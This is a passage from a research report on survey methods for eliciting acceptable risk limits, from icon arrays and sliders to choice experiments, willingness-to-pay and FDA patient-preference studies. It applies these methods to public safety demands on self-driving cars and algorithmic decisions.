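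This is encouraging, but the experiment does not establish how the pictures rank. The interval for the dots almost covers the one for the logarithmic ladder, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Even the difference between the dots and no picture is borderline (p of about 0.05 in the preliminary data). The interval of 1.3 to 2.9 also makes "consistent with proportional payment" a fairly weak claim. The same picture might help less in a quick online survey, because these respondents had the sheet at home for days and an interviewer on the telephone, whereas half the German respondents finished the driving survey in about four and a half minutes.

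How the risk was presented seemed to make no difference in a later survey in Spain and the UK. *Climate change, large risks, small risks, and the value per statistical life* (2024) asked people what they would pay for programmes that warn the public about heat waves and help those in danger. Respondents saw the risk of death with and without the programme in one of two formats. They would pay about €50 a year for ten years, virtually the same for both formats and both countries.

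One requirement for a calibrated tolerance is that people give the same answer to two equivalent presentations. Respondents who gave the numbers little attention could also do this, and the survey contains a sign that many gave them little. Economists divide the payment by the reduction in risk to get the "value per statistical life", the total that a large group would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Someone who pays €50 to lower the risk by 1 in 100,000 implies a value of €5 million. If the same person would also pay €50 to lower it by 5 in 100,000, the implied value is only €1 million. The value would stay constant if payments were proportional to the reduction in risk, but in the survey it ranged from €1.1 million to €4.7 million depending on the size of the reduction.

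People who rated their own risk from heat as very high were willing to pay more, so the respondents were not answering at random. They seem to have had a sensible general view of the programme that depended only partly on the probabilities. A survey of AI risk could easily produce similar answers, which would be stable across formats and countries but of little use for choosing between limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

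### Interactive displays

If a static picture helps, one that people can manipulate seems likely to help more, because building a graph requires paying attention to the number behind it. Some early evidence supported this idea. In a study by Natter and Berry, people who drew a bar chart of a drug's side effects had a more accurate sense of the risk than people who only looked at one. In a study by another group, participants clicked on squares in a grid until they uncovered a person with the disease, which narrowed the gap in risk perception between people who were good with numbers and people who weren't.

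Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman (2011), in *Cool but Counterproductive*, tested the idea on a larger scale and got the opposite result. They asked 3,354 American adults to imagine having thyroid cancer and choosing between two equally effective radiation treatments, beam therapy and seed therapy. Both could cause fatigue and mouth or throat problems. About half the participants saw these risks in finished icon arrays of 100 blocks. The others saw the same numbers above blank arrays and had to click or drag to fill in the right number of blocks.

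In one version of the scenario, seed therapy was better on both side effects. It caused fatigue in 11% of patients and mouth or throat problems in 15%, compared with 12% and 21% for the other treatment. Among people who answered the treatment question, 73.8% of those with static arrays chose seed therapy, compared with 61.6% of those who had filled in the arrays themselves (the interactive group). In another version, each treatment was better on one side effect, and 51.6% of the static group correctly identified which treatment caused more mouth or throat problems, compared with 43.8% of the interactive group.

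The interactive task also led more people to abandon the survey, with 23% of the interactive group leaving on the pages with the graphics, compared with about 3% of the static group. Those who continued spent a median of 155 seconds on the two pages in the interactive group and 52 seconds in the static group. If the people who left found the task hardest, comparing only the choices of those who stayed makes the interactive version look better than it was. Among everyone who started, 64.0% of the static group and 41.9% of the interactive group chose the better treatment.

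A clumsy interface may not be the whole problem, because even participants who filled in all four arrays correctly chose the better treatment slightly less often (67.5%) than the static group as a whole, though that difference could be chance. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues admit that they had not put the interface through outside usability testing. They also point out that healthy people answering a hypothetical question have less reason to persevere than real patients. This limits what the study can show about patients, but respondents to a survey about AI would be in much the same position as its participants.

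A later review, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024), found 181 studies of graphics for health risks, 24 of which included animation or interaction. It found no strong evidence that any of the four approaches used in these displays improved understanding, risk perception or behaviour over a static picture. The approaches were: letting people experience chance, for example by spinning a wheel; scattering the icons to show that nobody can predict who will be affected; revealing information in stages; and asking people to draw the risk themselves. In one of the studies, *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues, 2012), people did worse with moving icons and preferred static ones.

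A few results are more favourable. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (2023) drew on 11,169 users of a website that let people explore their risk of exposure. A good website can correct mistaken beliefs, but researchers can credit the interaction only if they show that people learn less from the same information on a static page. Most of the positive findings in the 2024 review don't show this, because they came from comparisons with numbers alone.

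Unlike most of these displays, the driving slider collected an answer as well as explaining a risk. Dragging a car is a natural way to show where it should be, and it may have been easier than filling in an array because respondents did not have to match a number. But Krügel and Uhl did not compare the slider with a static version of the main question. In their follow-up, most respondents could identify the safest position with the slider, and most could with two still pictures. These results suggest that people can use such a slider, but not that moving the car helped them understand the risk.

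### Starting points, end points and units

Sliders create some problems of their own, because the designer has to choose where the marker starts, where the scale ends and how much each step represents. *An alternative approach for eliciting willingness-to-pay* (2007) describes two similar problems in surveys about money. The opening price affects the final answer when an interviewer names a price and then raises or lowers it, and respondents who pick from a list of prices are influenced by the range of the list.

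The driving survey started the car at a random position, so no single starting point could bias all the answers in the same direction. The picture of the road also had an obvious middle to guide respondents. A probability slider has no such landmark, so its starting point could affect answers more.

Randomizing the starting points doesn't remove their pull on people's answers, if there is one. If every respondent wants a position of 60 but moves only four-fifths of the way there from starting points that average 50, the average answer will be 58. Groups with different preferences would then look more alike than they are, which would make people seem less sensitive to the size of a risk. Because the researchers know where each person started, they can at least measure the pull and correct for it.

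Individual answers may also be imprecise. When 51 people in the follow-up tried to find the safest position, their average was almost exactly right, but the standard error of 1.75 implies a standard deviation of about 12.5 positions. That is larger than the shift of about 9 positions that respondents made for five people against one. Averaging over hundreds of respondents removes most of this noise, so the slider can still compare groups well.

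The units and the answer format can also affect people's responses. Burson, Larrick and Lynch showed in two studies that people give more weight to a difference when the scale makes its number larger, such as when a price is given per year instead of per month. A slider marked in deaths per 10 million people might therefore produce stricter limits than one marked in deaths per million. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), people who answered with frequencies gave lower average estimates of avalanche probability than people who answered with percentages, and disagreed more with one another.

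A scale can also be too coarse for the risk being judged. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) told participants about drugs with side-effect risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, then asked them to estimate their own risk in whole percentages. Any answer above zero was therefore at least 10 times too high for the first drug and 100 times too high for the second. Participants did overestimate their risk, but for these two drugs the scale can't show by how much.

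### Drawing one chance in 30 million

One coloured dot in a grid of 1,000 shows a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the grid fits easily on a screen. The sheet that Corso and colleagues used can show 1 in 25,000 the same way. At that density, a risk of 1 in 30 million would need 1,200 sheets, or about 145 square metres of paper, with only one dot coloured. Fitting all the dots onto one sheet would put them about 0.06 millimetres apart, roughly the width of a hair.

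A linear slider does no better, because its steps are too large for very small risks. If it runs from 0 to 10% in 99 positions, like the driving slider, each step changes the risk by about 1 in 1,000. For someone who wanted a limit of 1 in 30 million, the smallest nonzero answer would be about 30,000 times too high.

A logarithmic slider solves the space problem. If it ran from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million, again in 99 positions, each step would change the risk by about 18%, and 1 in 30 million would be a little above the bottom. Researchers could put familiar risks beside it, as on the ladders, to show respondents that 1 in 30 million is about a sixth of an American's yearly chance of dying by lightning.

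The drawback is that distances on the slider become misleading. Moving from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million looks the same as moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, but the second move adds a million times as much risk. Small slips also cause large errors. If people missed their intended position by as much as they did in the driving follow-up, a typical answer would be wrong by a factor of about eight. The slider also has no zero, so it would need a separate button for people who would accept no risk.

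The choice of scale could determine the result for people with no firm opinion. Someone who leaves the marker in the middle accepts a risk of 1 in 20 on the linear slider and about 1 in 32,000 on the logarithmic one, a difference of a factor of almost 1,600. Researchers could detect this by giving each scale to half the sample. If the typical answers were far apart, neither would be a good basis for policy.

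Icon arrays and comparisons with towns suggest that a few people die while everyone else survives, which is accurate for car crashes but not for an accident that would kill everyone together. To show that risk, the dots would have to stand for something other than people, such as years, so that a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 became one year with such an accident out of 1,000. None of the experiments above tested this kind of picture.

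The strength of the evidence for pictures therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk. For risks of about 1 in 100 or more, icon arrays and labelled bars have the most evidence behind them. Around 1 in 10,000, the evidence for a dot grid or a logarithmic ladder comes mainly from the air-bag experiment. Below about 1 in 25,000, dot grids are impractical and a logarithmic scale with familiar comparisons is the most promising option, but Corso and colleagues did not ask anyone to value changes that small. Before relying on such a scale, researchers could repeat the air-bag experiment with smaller risks, asking one group about a risk of 1 in a million and another about 1 in 10 million, to see whether the answers differ.

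## How do surveys turn trade-offs into a limit on risk?

A survey can find a limit on risk only if respondents can refuse the risk, however clearly the survey shows it. People using the driving slider could not refuse, because every position carried some chance of a fatal crash. Health researchers and economists have developed questions that avoid this problem. In the threshold technique, they raise a risk until the respondent rejects it. In a discrete choice experiment, they infer the limit from a series of choices between options. In contingent valuation, they ask what people would pay to make a small risk smaller.

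The threshold technique and choice experiments produce a maximum acceptable risk, which is the highest probability of harm a person would accept for a stated benefit. Contingent valuation produces a price, which researchers can convert into a limit on risk.

### Raising the risk until people refuse

Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment*, used the threshold technique in an online survey of 982 UK adults. Respondents imagined that they had joint pain and that tests gave them a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. A preventive treatment would lower this to 20%, but it could cause mild side effects, a serious infection or another serious side effect. For the infection risk, the questions went as follows:

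1. The respondent chose between no treatment and a treatment with a 2% chance of serious infection.
2. If they chose the treatment, the next question raised the infection risk. If they refused it, the next question lowered the risk. The benefit and the other two risks stayed the same.
3. After at most two of these follow-up questions, the series ended. Anyone who had accepted the highest risk on offer wrote down their own limit, and anyone who had refused the lowest said whether they would accept any risk at all.

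The answers place each person's limit within a range. Suppose, for illustration, that Maria accepts the treatment at risks of 2% and 5% but refuses it at 10%. Her maximum acceptable risk is between 5% and 10%. If two other people have ranges of 0% to 2% and 10% to 20%, the midpoints of the three ranges are 1%, 7.5% and 15%, and their average is about 8%. Veldwijk and colleagues instead used interval regression, which estimates the average from the ranges without assuming that everyone is at the midpoint.

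On average, respondents would accept a 10.2% chance of serious infection in return for the lower chance of arthritis. Answers varied a lot, with about 6% of respondents accepting no infection risk at all and 0.9% accepting a 100% chance of infection. The latter group may have answered carelessly, though someone could reasonably prefer an infection to years of arthritis.

This kind of limit depends on what people get if they refuse. In this survey, refusing meant a 60% chance of a painful disease. In *Different diseases, different needs* (2024), a survey about gene therapy for a group of inherited disorders, refusing meant staying on current care. The same person could have quite different limits in the two surveys without being inconsistent. Researchers asking about AI would likewise have to tell people what happens if the system doesn't go ahead.

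### Working out the limit from choices

The same 982 people also completed a discrete choice experiment. Each answered 15 questions that offered two treatments and the option of no treatment. The treatments differed in six attributes: the chance of developing arthritis, how and how often the patient took the medicine, and the three risks. Researchers plan how the attributes vary, because if the most effective treatment were always the riskiest, nobody could tell whether effectiveness or risk had decided the choice.

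They then assume that each option has a score, called its utility, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. In the simplest model, the probability that someone chooses option A over option B depends on the difference in utility:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B)))

Two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and if one option's utility is one unit higher, its chance rises to 73%. A computer searches for the weights that best fit the choices people made. Veldwijk and colleagues used an extended version of this model in which the weights can differ from person to person.

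The maximum acceptable risk is the point at which the added risk exactly cancels the benefit. If utility changes in a straight line with both, then for a benefit *B*

maximum acceptable risk = (benefit weight × *B*) / |risk weight|

In the arthritis survey, each percentage-point reduction in the chance of disease added about 0.05 to a treatment's utility, and each percentage point of infection risk subtracted about 0.14. A 40-point reduction in the chance of disease is therefore worth 0.05 × 40 = 2 units, and the most infection risk people would accept for it is 2 / 0.14, or about 14 percentage points. Veldwijk and colleagues reported 14.0. At a 5% infection risk, the treatment's utility would still be 1.3 units higher than that of an otherwise identical option with neither the benefit nor the risk, so people should choose the treatment about 79% of the time.

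Respondents never saw an infection risk above 5%, so the 14% limit depends on extending the straight line to almost three times the highest risk in the questions. For serious side effects, the limit was 1.2%, twelve times the highest risk shown.

This formula also handles one risk at a time. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn that decision makers may misread the results, because patients have to accept all of a treatment's risks together. In the arthritis example, a 14% infection risk offsets the whole benefit. If the treatment also had a 1.2% risk of serious side effects, the two risks together would outweigh the benefit by about two to one. The respondent would accept roughly half of each at most, a 7% infection risk combined with a 0.6% risk of serious side effects.

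### Do the two methods agree?

Veldwijk and colleagues could compare the limits directly because the same people answered both sets of questions. The table shows how large an increase in each risk respondents would accept for the 40-point benefit. Increases are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Threshold technique | Choice experiment | Highest risk shown in the choice experiment |
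|---|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 18.1 (16.3 to 19.9) | 50.8 (34.7 to 66.8) | 10% |
| Serious infection | 10.2 (8.9 to 11.6) | 14.0 (10.9 to 17.1) | 5% |
| Serious side effects | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.0) | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.0) | 0.1% |

The methods give similar results for serious side effects but very different results for mild ones. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest that mild side effects looked unimportant in the choice experiment because people were weighing them against more serious risks. They also suspect that the threshold questions pulled answers towards the starting risk of only 5%. Extending the line may also have contributed, since 50.8% is about five times the highest risk shown in the choice experiment.

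For serious infection, the researchers count the overlapping intervals as agreement, which seems generous. The overlap is narrow, and if the two estimates were independent, they would differ by about 2.2 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. When the researchers simplified the choice model, either by assuming every effect was linear or by dropping the interaction between benefit and infection risk, the intervals no longer overlapped.

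*Means Can Be Deceiving* (Sutphin, Wallace and Reed, 2026) compared the methods again in a survey about devices that reopen blocked leg arteries. The 249 respondents said how much extra risk of dying within five years, on top of a baseline of 8%, they would accept for a device that made repeat procedures less likely. The two methods gave similar average limits, 13.0 percentage points for the choice experiment and 13.8 for the threshold technique. But for 48% of respondents, the two limits were more than 2 points apart. Some of that difference is probably noise, since a handful of choices gives only a rough estimate of one person's limit. Still, a survey can get the average about right while misjudging how many people would accept a particular risk.

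The choice of survey method can also shift the average limit. *An Empirical Comparison of Discrete Choice Experiment and Best Worst Scaling* compared choice experiments with a method in which people pick the best and worst features of an option. Among 429 respondents considering hip replacement, both methods gave similar weights, but the choice experiment produced higher risk limits in five of six scenarios.

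In the arthritis survey, the threshold technique was better than the choice experiment at detecting differences between groups. With the threshold technique, people with low health literacy, who have trouble with written medical information, would accept about 5 points more infection risk than people with high health literacy. It is hard to know whether they really tolerate more risk or had more trouble with the question. The choice experiment showed a difference in the same direction, but the result was too uncertain to rule out chance.

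### How a regulator used patients' limits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold, commissioned a choice experiment on weight-loss devices. The respondents were 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30, the usual definition of obesity.

In a draft of the questionnaire, the FDA's *Obesity Survey*, respondents compare eight pairs of devices that differ in the type of operation, the diet they require, how much weight people lose and for how long, the effect on a related illness such as diabetes, how long side effects last, and the chances of hospitalisation and death. Grids of 100 human figures show the chance of dying. In one sample question, device A leads to a loss of 15 pounds that lasts five years, with a 10% chance of death. Device B leads to a loss of 60 pounds that lasts one year, with a 1% chance of death. After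 choosing the better device, respondents say whether they would actually get it, because someone can prefer B to A and want neither.

*Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision*, by the FDA's research partner RTI International, reports that the study estimated both the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss and the smallest weight loss that would justify a given risk. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% chance of dying to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years. A typical patient would presumably want to lose more. The smallest risk of death shown in the draft survey was 1%, a hundred times larger. If the final survey kept those levels, the 0.01% figure was estimated by the model, since no respondent was offered a choice with that risk.

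The FDA drew on the study in 2015 when it approved the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical signals to a nerve involved in digestion. The FDA's *Maestro Rechargeable System* reports that the trial assigned 162 patients to the working device and 77 to a sham. After a year, the first group had lost 24.4% of their excess weight and the second 15.9%, a difference of 8.5 points that fell short of the 10-point goal. The trial also missed its goal of having at least 55% of patients with the device lose a fifth of their excess weight, as only 52.5% did. But nobody died, and 3.7% of patients had a serious problem related to the device or its implantation, well below the 15% limit.

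The FDA explained that the patient survey had shown that "a group of patients" would accept the implant's risks given how much weight they could expect to lose, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. RTI International calls this the first time a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device. The study's influence is hard to determine because the FDA also cited the trial and its advisory panel, and most of the panel had already supported approval in June 2014.

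The FDA still invites companies to submit this kind of evidence. Its guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), replaced a 2016 version, and in February 2026 the agency published a draft international guideline on such studies, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*. Regulators therefore have some experience using the risk limits that patients state, but they treat those limits as one input among others, and the limits apply to risks that patients choose to take.

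### Putting a price on a small risk

The air-bag experiment is an example of contingent valuation, in which people say what they would pay to reduce a risk. Written as a formula, the value of a statistical life is

value of a statistical life = willingness to pay / risk reduction

The value of a statistical life is the total a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, rather than the price of a particular person's life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $306 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $3.06 million and could expect one fewer death among them. In the American air-bag experiment, $306 was the median answer for the larger risk reduction among people who saw the sheet of 25,000 dots. Their median for half that reduction was $159, which implies a similar value of $3.18 million. Among people who saw no picture,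 the value was $2.6 million for the larger reduction and $4.7 million for the smaller one. A regulator using those answers could almost double the value of preventing a death by asking about the smaller reduction.

Economists also infer this value from wages. Hammitt and Tunçel (2023) explain the reasoning in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*. Suppose a worker could earn $400 more in a job with an extra 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death, or $500 less in a job that was safer by the same amount. If she stays where she is, $400 is too little to make her accept the extra risk, so she values a statistical life at more than $8 million. $500 is too much to give up for the extra safety, so she values it at less than $10 million. This assumes that she knows the risks and can choose between the jobs, which may not be true.

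Researchers can turn the price into a limit by dividing the value of a benefit by the value of a statistical life. If a technology gave each person benefits worth $500 a year and the value of a statistical life were $10 million, the highest acceptable risk of death would be 500 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year. The calculation works only for small risks, because someone who would take a 1 in 20,000 chance of death for $500 would not usually agree to certain death for $10 million.

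Even for small risks, the value depends on whether people are paying for a reduction in risk or being paid to give one up. Hammitt and Tunçel note that people generally demand more in the second case than they would pay in the first, and that researchers don't fully understand why. A new technology is closer to the second case, because the public would be accepting an added risk in return for benefits. If the right value were $20 million instead of $10 million, the limit in the example would fall to 1 in 40,000. A limit calculated from willingness to pay may therefore be too lenient.

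### Do people value safety or the product that provides it?

All these calculations assume that people are responding to the change in risk. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, tested this assumption in Sweden with eight ways of protecting cyclists and pedestrians. Some were private purchases, such as studded tyres or better bicycle lights. Others were tax-funded public measures, such as better lighting on paths. A phone app that warned nearby cars appeared as both a private purchase and a public measure.

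The researchers invited 20,067 members of a web panel and received 2,667 complete responses. For each of four measures, respondents chose the most they would pay from a list of monthly amounts, which ran from nothing to more than 100 kronor. The researchers told half the respondents that every measure would cut the risk of an accident by 50%, and the other half that it would cut the risk by 10%. They explained that halving the risk in a city of 10,000 people would reduce serious accidents from 20 to 10 a year.

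The table shows the average monthly payment for a 50% reduction, in kronor.

| Type of measure | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against slipping | 11.8 | 18.4 |
| Better lighting | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| Phone app | 10.8 | 7.9 |

The reduction in risk was always the same, but people would pay more than twice as much for their own lights as for their own app. More than half would pay nothing for the private app. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues think respondents may not have believed the private app would work, and may have trusted an app from the authorities more than one from a company. The second explanation is tentative because the gap between the public and private apps disappeared when the researchers excluded respondents who seemed to be rejecting the question, for example because they thought taxes were already too high.

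The size of the risk reduction made no detectable difference to how much people would pay. People offered a 50% reduction would pay 0.3 kronor a month less than people offered 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 less to 1.5 more. Someone who would pay 12 kronor a month for either reduction is paying about 144,000 kronor per serious accident prevented at 50% and 720,000 at 10%. The order of the questions mattered far more, with answers to the fourth question about 10 kronor lower than answers to the first.

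So the respondents seem to have valued the measure itself, or their own guess about how well it would work. The second is reasonable, since someone who doubts that an app can halve accidents has no reason to pay as if it could. But it creates a problem for any survey that states a probability. If respondents read that an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster but privately believe the chance is 1 in 100, their refusal to accept the system doesn't show that they would reject a risk of 1 in 10,000. Asking afterwards whether they believed the figure would help identify these people.

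### Would people do what they say?

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they would do if the choice were real. In payment surveys, people usually overstate what they would pay, because they don't have to pay the amount they state. The Swedish survey included three common checks for this bias.

One is a warning known as "cheap talk". Before the payment questions, the survey reminded respondents that people often overestimate what they would pay, and asked them to think about what they could afford. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues cite Penn and Hu's (2019) review of earlier experiments, which found that such warnings reduced the bias.

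Another approach is to ask people how certain they are of their answers. Respondents rated their certainty on a 10-point scale, and the researchers treated 8 or above as certain. Those people said they would pay less than the others, as we would expect if uncertain people exaggerate. Dropping the uncertain answers did not change the main comparisons between measures.

Researchers also check for consequentiality, meaning whether respondents think their answers will have any effect. People who expected the survey to influence Swedish road policy would pay about 8 kronor a month more than other respondents. This may be because they took the questions more seriously, or because people who like a measure are more hopeful that the government will adopt it. Keeping only respondents who were certain of their answers would probably lower the average payment, while keeping only those who expected the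 survey to matter would probably raise it, and neither group is clearly the right one to use.

These checks can reveal careless or doubtful answers, but only a comparison with real purchases can measure the bias, because nobody in the survey paid. For a maximum acceptable risk, it isn't clear which way the bias goes. A healthy person may accept a 10% chance of infection in a survey but refuse it in a clinic, while a person in real pain may accept more risk than they had expected. Medical researchers can at least compare survey answers with the treatments patients later choose. They can't do this for a catastrophe that would affect a whole society, because no individual gets to accept or refuse it.

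### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone

A patient who dislikes a device's risks can decline it, so the FDA could approve Maestro on the grounds that "a group of patients" would accept it, without exposing anyone else to its risks. That reasoning doesn't work for a risk that everyone has to live with.

Suppose ten people have maximum acceptable risks of 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 20% for some harm. The average is about 4.5%. If a treatment has a 4% risk, four of them take it and the other six decline. A technology that imposes the same risk on all ten exposes those six to more risk than they would accept, even though the risk is below the group's average. A limit for a shared risk therefore depends on the whole spread of answers. This makes the disagreement that Sutphin and colleagues found between individual limits serious, because two methods with the same average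 could give different shares of people who object.

Patients are also weighing a benefit to themselves against a harm to themselves. With a shared risk, one person may get most of the benefit while another faces most of the danger, and some of those in danger, such as young children, cannot answer a survey. Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk when they choose it than when it is imposed, but that estimate is too weak to use for converting a limit on chosen risks into one on imposed risks.

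Medical risks also mostly affect one patient at a time. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of dying from an operation might still refuse a 1% chance of an accident that would kill everyone at once. The arthritis, artery and weight-loss surveys asked only about a person's own treatment, so the risk limits they measured cannot show how much shared risk people would accept.

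## How safe do people say everyday AI systems must be?

Some AI systems are already in use, so researchers can count how often they fail. A self-driving car has a crash rate, and a program that predicts who will repay a loan has an error rate. When people state a limit for such a system, researchers can compare that limit with the system's actual record and with how well humans do the same job.

### Four or five times as safe as a human driver

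*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Respondents first read some statistics on road deaths. They then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Half rated the risks for human-driven cars and half for self-driving cars. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea.

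The researchers inferred how many times safer people think a self-driving car should be by comparing the risks that the same share of respondents would accept from each type of car, rather than asking for a number directly. Half of the South Korean respondents accepted a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from human-driven cars, but only about 1 in 455,000 from self-driving cars, which is 4.5 times lower. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The ratio for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and the ratio for property damage was 3.5 in both countries.

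Unlike the 1978 ratings, these limits are probabilities over a stated period. They are far below the risks that people live with. South Korea's rate of road deaths was about eight times what half the respondents would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times. Respondents had just read the statistics, so ignorance probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The wording may be partly responsible, since someone who finds road deaths "hard to accept" may still drive every day. The ratio between the limits for the two types of car is probably more informative than either limit alone, because a general tendency to answer strictly would lower the limits in both groups.

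Interviewers recruited the respondents in places like parks and shopping malls, so neither sample is representative. In an interview about the Chinese survey, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called their results "not conclusive".

A British survey suggests that many people would accept less. British law requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that in December 2024, 36.8% of 1,000 respondents would use a car that just met this standard, 56.5% would use one that was slightly safer, and about three in four would use one that was much safer. Only 3.7% would use one that was slightly less safe. But a careful and competent driver is presumably safer than an average one, so "slightly safer" could still mean a large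 improvement on present roads.

### Do people overrate their own driving?

People may demand so much of self-driving cars because they compare the cars' driving with their own, which they think is unusually good. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested this idea in two national American surveys and an experiment. In one survey, 1,745 people used a slider to show what share of the average driver's accidents a ride-sharing car would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% of the people asked about self-driving cars would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver.

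The same respondents estimated what share of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who gave higher answers also demanded more safety from self-driving cars.

That 66% could be accurate for most drivers. If 10 out of 100 drivers cause 70% of all accidents, the other 90 cause 30%, or a third as many each as the average driver. If everyone drove like those 90, two-thirds of accidents would disappear. The other survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, which is too high because only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

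The second survey had a different weakness. Its question about self-driving cars described safety as a lower chance of dying, then asked what percentage of drivers the car should outperform. Someone who wanted a car that was 50% safer might have answered 50, which on that scale means a car only as safe as an ordinary driver.

The experiment gives the best evidence on whether overconfidence causes the high demands. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants ranked their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd, and demanded less of human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not clearly change (p = 0.16). So correcting people's opinion of their own driving may not make them demand less of self-driving cars, even though people who think highly of their driving demand more. Some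 of that correlation could come from people who tend to choose high numbers on any slider.

### A stricter limit or disbelief?

As with the Swedish phone app, people may demand a better safety record from a machine because they doubt the figures they are given, even if they would accept the same risk from a machine as from a person. Liu and colleagues tested the role of trust by telling students in China and South Korea that a taxi was exactly as safe as the average driver. Students who read that the taxi drove itself trusted it less and found the risk less acceptable than students who read about a human driver. Lower trust statistically accounted for the lower acceptance, but greater fear did not.

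The trust question asked how much people trusted the car's "driving performance", which the researchers had just described as average. A low answer may therefore mean that the student expected the car to drive worse than described. Another group of 120 Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as an average driver. They trusted its driving about as much as the other students had trusted the human driver's (6.02 out of 10 for the taxi and 6.12 for the human) and found the risk equally acceptable. If they had fully believed the figure, they should have trusted the taxi more. They seem to have discounted the claim and judged the taxi much as they would a human driver, although trust can depend on more than accident rates.

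*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) also found that trust mattered in a national survey of 5,255 Americans. People who were more worried about AI saw more danger on their local roads, but how they compared AI with human drivers depended on trust rather than worry.

Underestimating how dangerous human driving is can also make a respondent's limit look stricter than they intended. In the British survey, 92% of people underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Suppose someone who believes the lower figure would accept 10,000 such casualties a year from self-driving cars. They would be asking for a 66% reduction while believing they were asking for 12%.

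Correcting these mistakes may not change people's minds, though. The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Discussing casualty figures mainly reinforced what participants already believed. Those who thought well of British drivers considered the number of casualties proportionate to the amount of driving, while the others considered it high. Most participants still rejected the average driver as a standard for self-driving cars.

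### Cars that already meet the demand

A car that is five times as safe as a human driver has 80% fewer accidents. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If Waymo's figure is right, its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on this measure. That is safer than the Chinese and Korean respondents required for injuries and about as safe as they required for deaths, although deaths may not fall by the same proportion as injury crashes.

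*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports on a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Only about a quarter said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. The share was nearly 72% among people who had already ridden in one and 21% among everyone else. Riding in one may reassure people, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to try it. The survey did not ask how safe the cars would have to be.

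Regulators also consider more than injuries. According to the same Fortune report, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. The British workshop participants would probably have understood the decision. They agreed that arriving without an incident was not enough if the car broke rules on the way, so a limit on crashes covers only part of what they wanted from a safe driver.

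### Wrong predictions about loans and crime

Surveys about self-driving cars rarely ask people how often they think the cars fail. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) asked people both how many errors they expected and how many they would accept. Interviewers questioned 3,086 people from a representative German household panel about credit scoring, reoffending, job applications and healthy living. For credit scoring, respondents imagined 100 people who could not pay their debts, estimated how many the credit agency Schufa would wrongly rate as solvent, and gave the highest number they would accept. They also answered for the opposite error, rating a solvent person as insolvent.

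Respondents expected about 20% to 30% of decisions to be wrong but would accept only 5% to 7%. Mistaken beliefs cannot explain this gap, since people rejected the error rates they expected.

To compare respondents' expectations with actual accuracy, the researchers used a measure that is 0.5 for a program that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, scored 0.68. Respondents' estimates implied an average of 0.75, and 61% of them overrated it. The evidence that people overrate credit scoring is weaker than the study's title suggests. Schufa reported a score of 0.81, while respondents' estimates implied an average of 0.80, and 45.5% of them overrated it.

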